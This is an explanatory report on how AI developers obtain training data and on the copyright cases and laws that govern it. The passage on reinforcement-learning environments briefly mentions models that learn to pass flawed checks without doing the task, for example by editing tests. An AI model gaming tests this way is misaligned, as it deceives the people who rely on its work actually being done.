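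Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, or they can have a network company block them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the world's web domains, can refuse a crawler's connection. Since July 2025 it has asked new customers whether they want to block AI crawlers. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would adopt stricter defaults for new domains from September 15, 2026, blocking training crawlers on pages with advertisements but allowing search crawlers.

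They also proposed to treat any crawler that gathers pages for both search and training, such as Googlebot, as a training crawler. A publisher that blocked training could then disappear from Google's results unless Google split its crawler in two. Google offers a robots.txt label, Google-Extended, that lets sites refuse to have their pages used to train Gemini models, but the label doesn't cover the AI answers inside Google search. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's strategy chief, told Digiday before the deadline that the company was still looking for a way to keep publishers visible in search.

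Charging AI crawlers has gone more slowly than blocking them. In July 2025 Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl, which was meant to let sites charge for each page crawled, but a year later it was still in a closed trial, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*. Cloudflare has since decided that crawls are a poor measure of value, because a crawler may fetch a page once and a chatbot may then cite it thousands of times. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* names two partners for a replacement, Ceramic.ai and You.com, neither of which is a frontier developer. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes the new system, in trial since September 30, in which AI companies report how they used the content and Cloudflare bills them and pays the owners.

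Payment per use works for chatbot answers, where someone can count the citations, but not for training. One page in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens changes the whole model very slightly, and nobody can tell which answers it contributed to.

Blocking has probably helped publishers most as a bargaining tool. Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc, credits it for what he calls real momentum in licensing. Cloudflare counts more than 50 large content deals in the year to July 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand, but it has an interest in claiming credit for them and does not disclose the prices.

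### Books

Books are long, edited and mostly absent from the open web, so developers value them as training data. For years, several developers downloaded them from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies. Court records in a lawsuit against Anthropic show that it downloaded more than seven million copies in 2021 and 2022, at least five million of them from Library Genesis. At 150,000 tokens a book, seven million copies would contain about a trillion tokens, though many titles appear more than once.

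Meta's records show that its AI managers discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, but negotiations were slow, and publishers often could not license books for AI training because authors had kept those rights. Meta dropped the effort, and its employees then used file-sharing software to download material from shadow libraries, although one engineer wrote that doing this from a corporate laptop did not feel right. The downloads came to at least 81.7 terabytes, according to filings in a lawsuit that authors brought against the company.

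In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, and began buying millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. This was slower than downloading pirated copies but raised fewer legal problems. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training on the scans was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims.

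Buying and scanning books is cheap by comparison. If a used copy and its scanning cost $20, which is a guess, two million books would cost $40 million. But a buyer has to find the copies, and rare or recent titles cost more. A developer can also use books that are out of copyright. In June 2025 Harvard's library released nearly a million volumes containing 242 billion tokens, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. But books that old can't teach a model much about modern medicine or software.

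### Licenses

A license gives a developer lawful access to material it could not crawl, and usually a steady supply of new material. The contracts are private, so the price figures come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices for News Corp and the New York Times, Reuters for Reddit and Shutterstock, and Bloomberg for HarperCollins.

| Owner | Developer | Reported price | Term | What the developer gets |
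|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million, partly in credits | Five years from 2024 | Current and archived articles, for answers and for improving its products |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years from 2025 | Excerpts and summaries in Amazon's products; training |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | Reddit's data contracts run two to three years | A live feed of posts; training |
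| Shutterstock | OpenAI, among others | $25 million to $50 million each for some other buyers | Six years from 2023 for OpenAI | Images, videos, music and their descriptions; training |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a title, shared with the author | Three years | Training on selected older nonfiction, if the author agrees |
| Universal Music | Udio, a music-generation company | Undisclosed; part of a lawsuit settlement | Undisclosed | Recordings and songs for a new, licensed service |

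Some deals cover a model's answers rather than its training. The Washington Post's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT's answers. Developers need recent reporting for answers because training data doesn't include events after its end date. For training, a news archive offers far less text than the open web.

Licensing is too expensive to replace crawling. At $5,000 a title, licenses for 100 million long books, enough to fill a modern dataset, would cost $500 billion, several times what OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors together have ever earned. Developers therefore license data they can't get otherwise or might be sued for using. Whether a source gets paid depends as much on its bargaining power as on the quality of its data. Reddit could charge Google because its posts are recent and numerous and it can block crawlers, while a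 blogger has no comparable leverage. Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had kept visiting after the company said they had stopped.

### Data that people write on request

For the later stages of training, developers mostly pay people to make data. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to teach an early model to follow instructions. A year later Meta trained Llama 2 on 27,540 written sample answers and about 1.4 million comparisons between two responses. Ordinary educated workers could do most of that work. Models have since become good enough that only a specialist can spot their mistakes, so vendors now recruit doctors, lawyers, physicists and programmers.

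Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, said in late 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying over 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build the kinds of spreadsheets that junior bankers make. Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer must contain. A second model uses these rubrics to grade thousands of attempts, so an expert who works for an afternoon can produce feedback on far more text than they could read.

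The simulated tasks for reinforcement learning take more work to make. An environment for training an agent might be a working copy of an online store, with an instruction to return a damaged item and a program that checks the store's database to see whether the refund went through. Each part has to be right. If the checker is flawed, the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, for example by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass. Epoch AI interviewed people who build and buy these environments and found that a task typically cost between $200 and $2,000. Ten thousand tasks at $1,000 each would cost $10 million.

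The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on experts, environments and related data costs, rising to $8 billion in 2030. Anthropic's managers had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's 2025 figure was about 6 percent of its cloud bill for that year. Developers are therefore limited less by money than by shortages of qualified people and of tasks whose results a program can check reliably.

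Data vendors are a security problem because they see what their customers are working on. The vendors Surge AI and Scale AI both served several competing developers. Surge had more than $1 billion of revenue in 2024, and Scale had about $870 million. When Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale. Business Insider then found that Scale had kept instructions for Meta, Google and xAI projects in Google documents that anyone with the link could open.

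In spring 2026, attackers broke into Mercor's systems by tampering with LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software. Wired reported that Meta paused its projects with Mercor. Such a leak can reveal which skills a developer is training and how it grades them, which may be more useful to a competitor than the training examples. Other companies' confidential information can also leak to AI developers. According to Wired, OpenAI asked contractors in early 2026 to upload real work from past jobs after removing anything confidential, which left the contractors to judge what their former employers would object to sharing.

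### Text that models write

Models now generate a good deal of the training data, and developers call this part synthetic data. Olmo 3 is a rare case in which the public can see how much. After pretraining, the Allen Institute trained the model further on a mix of about 100 billion tokens. The paper *Olmo 3* lists the sources in that mix, and the synthetic ones add up to 58 percent of it. The synthetic data included mathematics problems, Python programs, and quizzes that a model had made from Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts. Some of it was step-by-step reasoning from other organizations' models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

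Synthetic text is cheap. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, which takes 635,000 H100-hours at 35 percent utilization and costs about $1.3 million at $2 an hour. The real cost would be higher because chips seldom reach that utilization when generating text, but a trillion tokens from Reddit or a publisher would cost far more.

Training on synthetic text can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns only from the output of the one before it, rare facts and unusual phrasing vanish first, and after several rounds the text turns to nonsense. They called this model collapse. Other researchers found that the collapse largely disappears if developers add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text, and developers do add it in practice. Checking the synthetic text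 helps even more. For example, a developer can ask a model for a thousand solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and keep those that pass the tests. The solutions that remain may be better than what the model would normally write.

Companies commonly train models on the outputs of their own stronger models, a practice called distillation, and many developers of open models invite others to do the same with theirs. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model along with six smaller models trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Its license let anyone train models on R1's outputs.

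Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is disputed when the other model belongs to a competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them.

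Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the accusation is legally weaker than it sounds. A developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to identify the people behind the false accounts and enforce a judgment in China. Copyright offers little help, since American law does not protect text without a human author. The fraudulent accounts are the most promising ground for a case, because deceiving a company to gain access may break computer-crime laws regardless of how the user trains on the answers. Developers rely more on technical defenses. They ban suspicious accounts and show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be the most useful part to copy.

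How much Chinese developers gained from distillation is disputed. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The volumes Anthropic described can support either view. If each of the 16 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of a pretraining dataset, so a developer would still have to do its own pretraining. But 16 million is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to pass R1's reasoning skills to its smaller models. Distillation probably saves a developer much of the expensive training that follows pretraining, but does little for a company that can't pretrain a model itself.

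### Is the data running out?

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, forecast that developers would probably use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024 because researchers had learned that well-filtered web pages train models about as well as books and edited articles, and that a model can usefully read the same text several times. They now estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet.

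Published datasets have not grown at the rate that forecast implies. To get from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2028, they would have to double a little more than once a year, reaching about 67 trillion in 2026. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), on a mid-sized model from the Chinese retailer JD.com, reports 20.7 trillion tokens. The largest figures that major developers published in 2025 were 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and about 40 trillion for one of Meta's Llama 4 models. The strongest closed models may have used more.

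Developers have not run out of text, but they seem to be short of good text. In its example of how it sampled from 8 trillion tokens of cleaned English web pages, the Allen Institute discards the worst 40 percent and repeats the best 5 percent seven times. A developer with plenty of excellent pages would have no reason to repeat them. But the amount of usable text depends a good deal on how existing crawls are cleaned. Looser rules nearly tripled the number of documents that passed the rule-based step for *CuraWeb*, and a better extraction tool added 17 percent to the tokens in *AICC*.

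New writing adds little to the supply of training data. Common Crawl's August crawl included 0.7 billion new pages. If about 15 percent of them survived cleaning, as *CuraWeb*'s unique documents did, and they were as long on average as Olmo 3's documents, they would add about 90 billion tokens. At that rate, a year of crawls would add roughly a trillion tokens to a dataset of 15 trillion. Developers' own crawlers reach pages that Common Crawl does not, but many of the new pages are machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite examined 65,000 articles from Common Crawl in 2025 and judged that about half of the recent ones were written mainly by AI, though tools for detecting such text make mistakes.

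Models have improved quickly since 2024, contrary to the simplest reading of the forecasts. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which is limited by the supply of problems with checkable answers. Mathematics and programming have many such problems, and models are strongest there. Writing a program that checks a legal strategy or a diagnosis is much harder, so developers still depend on experts' time in fields like law and medicine.

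## Is it legal in the United States to train on copyrighted works?

Most of what developers collect is under copyright, and they have licenses for only a small part of it. American law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works. Developers copy each work when they download or scan it, again when they clean and store the text, and again when they feed the text to the model. Without the owner's permission, these copies are legal only if they count as fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying.

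No appeals court has decided whether fair use covers training a model that writes text. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that fair use covered the training in the cases before them, but they disagreed about the reasons and about how to treat pirated books. Many more cases are pending. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who tracks them, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025 that he had counted 44 copyright suits against AI companies.

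### The four factors

Fair use is a defense, so the company that did the copying has to prove it. The Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it;
- the nature of the work, with more protection for novels than for factual writing;
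- how much of the work the copier took, compared with what the purpose required;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts usually decide fair use cases on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work. The closest older precedent is Google's book search, for which Google scanned millions of library books without permission. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this was fair use. Users could search the full text of a book but saw only snippets, which were too short to replace it. AI developers similarly argue that they copy whole works but their customers normally can't read those works through the model.

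Judges apply the fair use factors to each use of a work separately, so a court can rule that training on books is fair use and still find that the developer infringed copyright in acquiring or storing them.

### Bought books and pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled separately on each thing Anthropic had done with the books.

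The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that the training was fair use. According to *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sher Tremonte, he called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to the way people read books, absorb their themes and style, and later write something new. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so the ruling does not settle cases where a model does.

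Alsup also approved Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. Anthropic destroyed the paper copies, so it still had one copy of each book, in a searchable form that took up less space.

Alsup refused to excuse the pirated books. Anthropic had put them in a permanent library for any future use and kept copies even after deciding not to train on them. He held that keeping such a library was a separate use that was not transformative, and that the pirated copies displaced sales. He did not decide whether a developer may download a pirated book, train on it and then delete it, though he wrote that he doubted any company could justify taking a book it could have bought.

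### What $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies. Anthropic's main risk was statutory damages, a sum per work that the owner of a registered copyright can claim without proving any loss. The law sets it between $750 and $30,000, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, which implies some 500,000 works. Other awards for the same number of works would have come to very different totals:

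| Award per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the minimum | $375 million |
| $3,000, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $15 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $75 billion |

An award near the top would almost certainly have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025, so the company had a strong reason to settle even though it had won on training.

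The 500,000 works are far fewer than the seven million downloaded copies, partly because some copies were duplicates. The class, meaning the owners the suit represented, was also limited to owners of books with a standard identification number and a copyright registered in time. Owners of the other books received nothing. They kept the right to sue, but without statutory damages, a suit over one copy of a book is seldom worth the cost.

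The court gave final approval to the settlement on July 20, 2026. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that copyright owners gave up only claims over conduct up to August 25, 2025, and none over what the AI writes. An author who took the money can still sue if Claude reproduces a chapter, or if Anthropic pirated the book again after that date. Anthropic agreed to destroy the downloaded files but did not have to withdraw any model.

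Buying and scanning the same 500,000 books would have cost about $10 million, at a guess of $20 each, so piracy was 150 times as expensive. But the settlement equals only about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, so it probably won't deter a rich developer that wants books it can't buy.

### Meta's narrow win

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits on the same court as Alsup, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal and that developers would generally need to pay.

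Chhabria's reason was market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and its customers use the model to write and sell hundreds of thousands more. None of the new books copies a passage from the old ones, but readers buy only so many romances, so the original authors lose sales. Chhabria thought judges should count that loss as market harm, because the copying made the new books possible. He expected it to hurt unknown writers more than famous ones. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had barely raised the point and offered no meaningful evidence of it. The ruling covers only those thirteen.

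The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries to train on them, and Chhabria judged the download as a step in the training, which he had found to be fair use. He postponed ruling on the plaintiffs' claim that Meta had also passed copies to other people through file-sharing software. Sag (2026), a law professor, takes a position between the two in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that getting books from "unsavory sources" is not a separate use but may matter to the market factor, where courts can ask whether the developer had lawful access.

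### The argument over dilution

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had endorsed a similar theory in a May 2025 report. The office read the word "effect" in the statute broadly enough to include dilution, but conceded that this was "uncharted territory". It concluded that training for noncommercial research is likely to be fair use if the output does not reproduce the works, and that copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be. President Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she is challenging the dismissal.

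The Trump administration rejects the theory. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI, argues that Chhabria wrongly treated training and output as a single use. The filing gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If learning from a work and later competing with it were one use, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for everything she published. Copyright protects an author's expression, not a genre such as the romance novel. Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* goes further and calls the Copyright Office's view unconstitutional.

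The Didion comparison leaves out scale. A model with millions of users might fill a market in a way one writer cannot, and courts can ask under the fourth fair use factor what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread.

Authors have a harder problem with causation. If a developer removed one novelist's books from the training data, the model would write romances about as well as before. The lost sales come from copying everyone's books together, so no single author can trace them to the copying of their own books. Sag similarly objects that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective and speculative harm. A large publisher or a class of authors would have a better chance of proving dilution than thirteen individuals did, but Chhabria acknowledged that the theory had never decided a case.

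### The first appeal

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a search engine for lawyers, a much simpler product than a chatbot. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built it to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Thomson Reuters declined to license its content to ROSS, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

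ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Lawyers had used the headnotes to write legal questions and matched each with good and bad answers from judicial opinions. ROSS trained its tool on the memos to pick out passages that answered a question. The tool never showed users the headnotes.

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, hearing the case in the US District Court for the District of Delaware, largely refused to rule for Thomson Reuters. In his February 2025 opinion, he said he had since studied the material more closely, and he held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

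The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld his decision on September 29, 2026. It found the copying "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. ROSS also did not need to copy them, since anyone can use the judicial opinions for free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court as saying that "ease is not a justification for copying." The court also found that ROSS's product threatened Westlaw's sales.

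| Factor | Bartz: training a chatbot on books | Kadrey: training a chatbot on books | ROSS: training a search tool on headnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta | Favors Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favors the authors | Favors the authors | Slightly favors ROSS |
| Amount taken | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta | Favors Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta, for lack of evidence | Favors Thomson Reuters |

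In all three cases the losing side won on the nature of the work, which shows that this factor carries little weight. The judges' findings on the amount taken matched their findings on purpose, because a judge who accepts the purpose will usually accept the copying it requires.

The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. In a footnote, it distinguished ROSS's tool, which could only return existing passages, from generative models, which can produce original expression. The footnote helps OpenAI and Anthropic argue that their training is transformative, but it does not decide that question. It also does not settle cases in between, such as a model trained on Westlaw's headnotes to write its own answers to legal questions. That model would generate new text but still compete directly with Westlaw.

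ROSS asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Schliep, 2026, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2 (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). ROSS has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, a copyright owner who wants to rely on the ruling could probably sue them in Delaware, where it binds the trial judges.

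### Does a lost license fee count as harm?

The Third Circuit also counted the loss of a possible license fee. It found that a market for licensing headnotes as training data was "rapidly developing", although Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to anyone.

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, contrasts this with the two California rulings. Alsup accepted, for the sake of argument, that authors might one day sell training licenses for their books, but he ruled that the Copyright Act gives them no right to that market. Chhabria called the existence of such a market irrelevant because counting the lost fees would be circular. An owner has a right to a fee only if the use is not fair, so a judge who counts the lost fee against fair use has already assumed that the use is not fair.

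The other side replies that some of these markets already exist. In the ROSS appeal, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), from fifteen law professors, argued that counting the licensing market is not circular. Developers pay for text, and an owner that sells licenses to some of them loses money when another copies for free. But some of those buyers pay only because they fear losing in court. If judges consistently held that training was fair use, much of the market would disappear.

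Second Circuit precedent offers a way to decide whether lost licensing fees count. In 1994 that court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, and it counted the lost fees because publishers already had a workable system for selling photocopying licenses. In a 2006 case it refused to count fees for a transformative use. The two rulings make the purpose of the use a threshold question, and Baker Botts suggests reading the recent AI rulings the same way. On that reading, a judge who finds the training transformative may disregard the fees, but otherwise the fees may decide the market factor, as they helped to do in ROSS.

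If courts count lost licensing fees as market harm, lawyers will argue about which licenses are comparable. OpenAI's reported deal with News Corp covers both training and the use of articles in ChatGPT's answers, so its price does not show what training alone is worth. Microsoft's payment of $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books is better evidence because it was for training. Sag argues that a license signed to get access to hard-to-get material, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not prove a broader market. Each license a developer signs to reduce its legal risk may also help another copyright owner argue that a market exists.

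### The cases against OpenAI

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Since April 2025 Stein has handled these and about a dozen similar cases together.

On September 4, 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) covers five news cases, and the company filed a separate brief on books. OpenAI argues that pretraining on news articles is fair use. It also argues that the tool that lets ChatGPT read live web pages has an implied license from sites that did not opt out. If Judge Stein accepts the license argument, a site owner who has never heard of OpenAI's crawlers could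 count as having consented to them.

PPC Land reports that OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions of articles in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million copied articles. OpenAI's figure, about one in 830,000 logs, is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces a whole article, though it excludes answers that closely summarize one. The publishers' figure measures the copying itself, which OpenAI still has to justify as fair use.

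The 10.8 million figure would also affect damages. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion if the publishers registered every article in time and each article counts as a separate work. The Copyright Act treats a compilation as one work, so OpenAI could argue that each day's newspaper counts once. If each newspaper had 100 articles, the minimum would fall to $81 million.

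The book authors' claim is more like the one Anthropic paid to settle. Authors Guild (2026) says OpenAI and Microsoft pirated books, copied them for training and traded them with each other "as currency".

Both sides have also fought over the evidence. In July the Times and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence in its training data and chat logs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in the fall, after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had not disclosed funding it.

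In its September 1 filing, the Justice Department supports OpenAI on training. It rejects dilution and argues that paid licensing would leave AI development to the few companies that can afford licenses and would mostly subsidize large, established publishers. The cost argument has some merit, since licensing a whole modern dataset at HarperCollins's price would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But the department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, and it limits its argument to the training stage. It does not defend how OpenAI acquired its books, which may be the company's weakest point after Bartz.

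Stein does not have to follow the government's view. He accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6. OpenAI had already quoted 20 briefs in its support, including the government's (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein had not ruled by early December, and the losing side will almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit.

### Technical barriers and copyright notices

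Fair use may not protect a developer that bypasses a technical barrier to get its data. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, and the Second Circuit read it in 2001 as punishing the bypass itself, whatever the person does with the work afterward. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, so a developer that bypassed the protection on a million videos could owe between $200 million and $2.5 billion.

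The main dispute is over what counts as a barrier. In December 2025 Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken this law by ignoring robots.txt, a file that sites use to ask crawlers to stay away but that cannot block them. The ruling gave owners more reason to rely on measures that block crawlers. Record companies accused Suno, a music generator, of bypassing the code that prevents downloads of YouTube's streams. Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping companies, alleging that they evaded Google's defenses to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. If such claims succeed, a site that blocks crawlers at its server will have a much stronger case than one that relies on robots.txt.

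The same act also forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, to hide infringement. This could matter a great deal to developers, because the software that extracts an article from a web page often discards the notice along with the menus and advertisements. The owner can sue without a registered copyright, and damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit revived claims of this kind by two media companies against OpenAI. The companies still have to prove that OpenAI removed the information and knew the removal would help conceal infringement.

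### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle the question with a statute, but the White House has advised it not to. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House said that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break the law. It encouraged lawmakers to consider letting copyright owners license their works collectively, as songwriters do for public performances, but suggested that Congress not specify when a license is required.

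Two bills in Congress would go further. The TRAIN Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their work. Owners usually can't see the training data until a court orders the company to disclose it. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in July 2025 would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent, which would largely remove the fair-use defense for training. Like the other pending bills, both lapse in early January.

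### What a developer can rely on

The safest way to train on a book without a license is to buy a print copy, scan it, destroy the paper and train on the scan. Even this method relies on one trial judge's ruling, which does not bind other judges and which no appeals court reviewed because the case settled. The general argument that training a chatbot is transformative has more support, from both California judges, the Justice Department and, indirectly, the Third Circuit's footnote. Developers' position on the market factor is much less secure, and an owner with good evidence of lost sales could still win before a judge who agrees with Chhabria.

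Statutory damages are so large that developers can't safely rely on pirated copies, even though Chhabria excused Meta's downloads. Training a specialized product on a competitor's work, as ROSS did, is also a serious risk. None of these rulings protects a model that gives users long passages of a copyrighted text.

Legal 500 advises companies to record where each dataset came from, on what terms, and whether a license was available. Such records help a careful developer, but plaintiffs can use them against a careless one, as they did in the Meta case with employees' messages about downloading from shadow libraries.

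Unlawful training would also be harder to fix than unlawful acquisition. Anthropic could delete its pirated files and keep its models, but a developer can't cleanly remove one newspaper's articles from a finished model. The Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and the Times asked in its 2023 complaint for models that contain its work to be destroyed. The Justice Department argues that a few outputs reproducing articles would not justify a remedy that shuts down training. If Stein or an appeals court held that the training itself infringed copyright, OpenAI might have to pay for a license or retrain its models without the articles.

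## What do other countries' copyright laws allow, and what must be disclosed?

Under fair use, American developers find out in court whether their training was legal. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have statutes with text-and-data-mining exceptions, which permit copying for automated analysis. All three predate ChatGPT. In Britain, Australia and several other large countries, commercial developers have no such exception.

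### What the exceptions permit

The EU's rules are in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research organizations mine works for science, and owners can't refuse. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone, including companies, but lets owners opt out. The directive defines mining broadly, as Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training* explains. It covers any automated analysis of digital material that looks for information such as patterns and trends. A developer that relies on Article 4 has to:

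1. have lawful access to the work, through the open web, a subscription or some other contract;
2. check whether the owner has reserved the right to mine it, and get a license if so;
3. copy the work only for the purpose of mining;
4. delete the copies once it no longer needs them for that purpose.

The second step applies to printed works as well. In 2024 Penguin Random House began printing a reservation on the copyright pages of its books. A developer that bought and scanned print books in Europe, as Anthropic did in the United States, would have to check those pages first.

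Japan's exception, in force since 2019, covers any use of a work if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, and the statute gives data analysis as an example. Companies can rely on it, and copyright owners have no right to opt out. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said that copying a database sold for data analysis would cause such harm. It also said that the exception does not cover training meant to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works.

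Singapore's 2021 law also covers commercial mining, and it voids any contract term that forbids such mining. But the developer must have lawful access to the works, so it can't bypass a paywall, and it generally can't use copies it knows are pirated. Singapore's exception therefore would not have covered Anthropic's downloads from shadow libraries, and the EU's almost certainly would not have either. Japan's statute does not mention lawful access, so the answer there is less clear.

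### What counts as an opt-out?

For works on the web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as the example of an appropriate way to reserve rights. A robots.txt file clearly qualifies. Courts disagree about whether a sentence in a website's terms of use does.

The leading case concerns a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German nonprofit, downloaded it from a stock agency's site, although the agency's terms prohibited automated downloading. LAION was building a dataset of 5.85 billion images with descriptions, which developers have used to train image generators. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION because it was doing research, but Mondaq's *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* reports that the judges also thought a clear statement in ordinary language could be a valid opt-out. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025, holding that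 the agency's notice was not machine-readable, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Courts elsewhere are also split. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* describes two rulings, neither of them about AI training. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that software must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban in a website's data policy.

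Developers object that a crawler visiting millions of sites can't consult a lawyer about each one. Owners answer that companies selling software that understands language can use it to read a notice. Cost is no longer a good reason not to do this. If each of the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August crawl had 3,000 tokens of terms, a model with 10 billion active parameters could read them all in about 1,900 H100-hours, for around $4,000. This wasn't realistic in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph. It is still difficult to find the right page and interpret vague wording, such as a ban on "commercial reuse".

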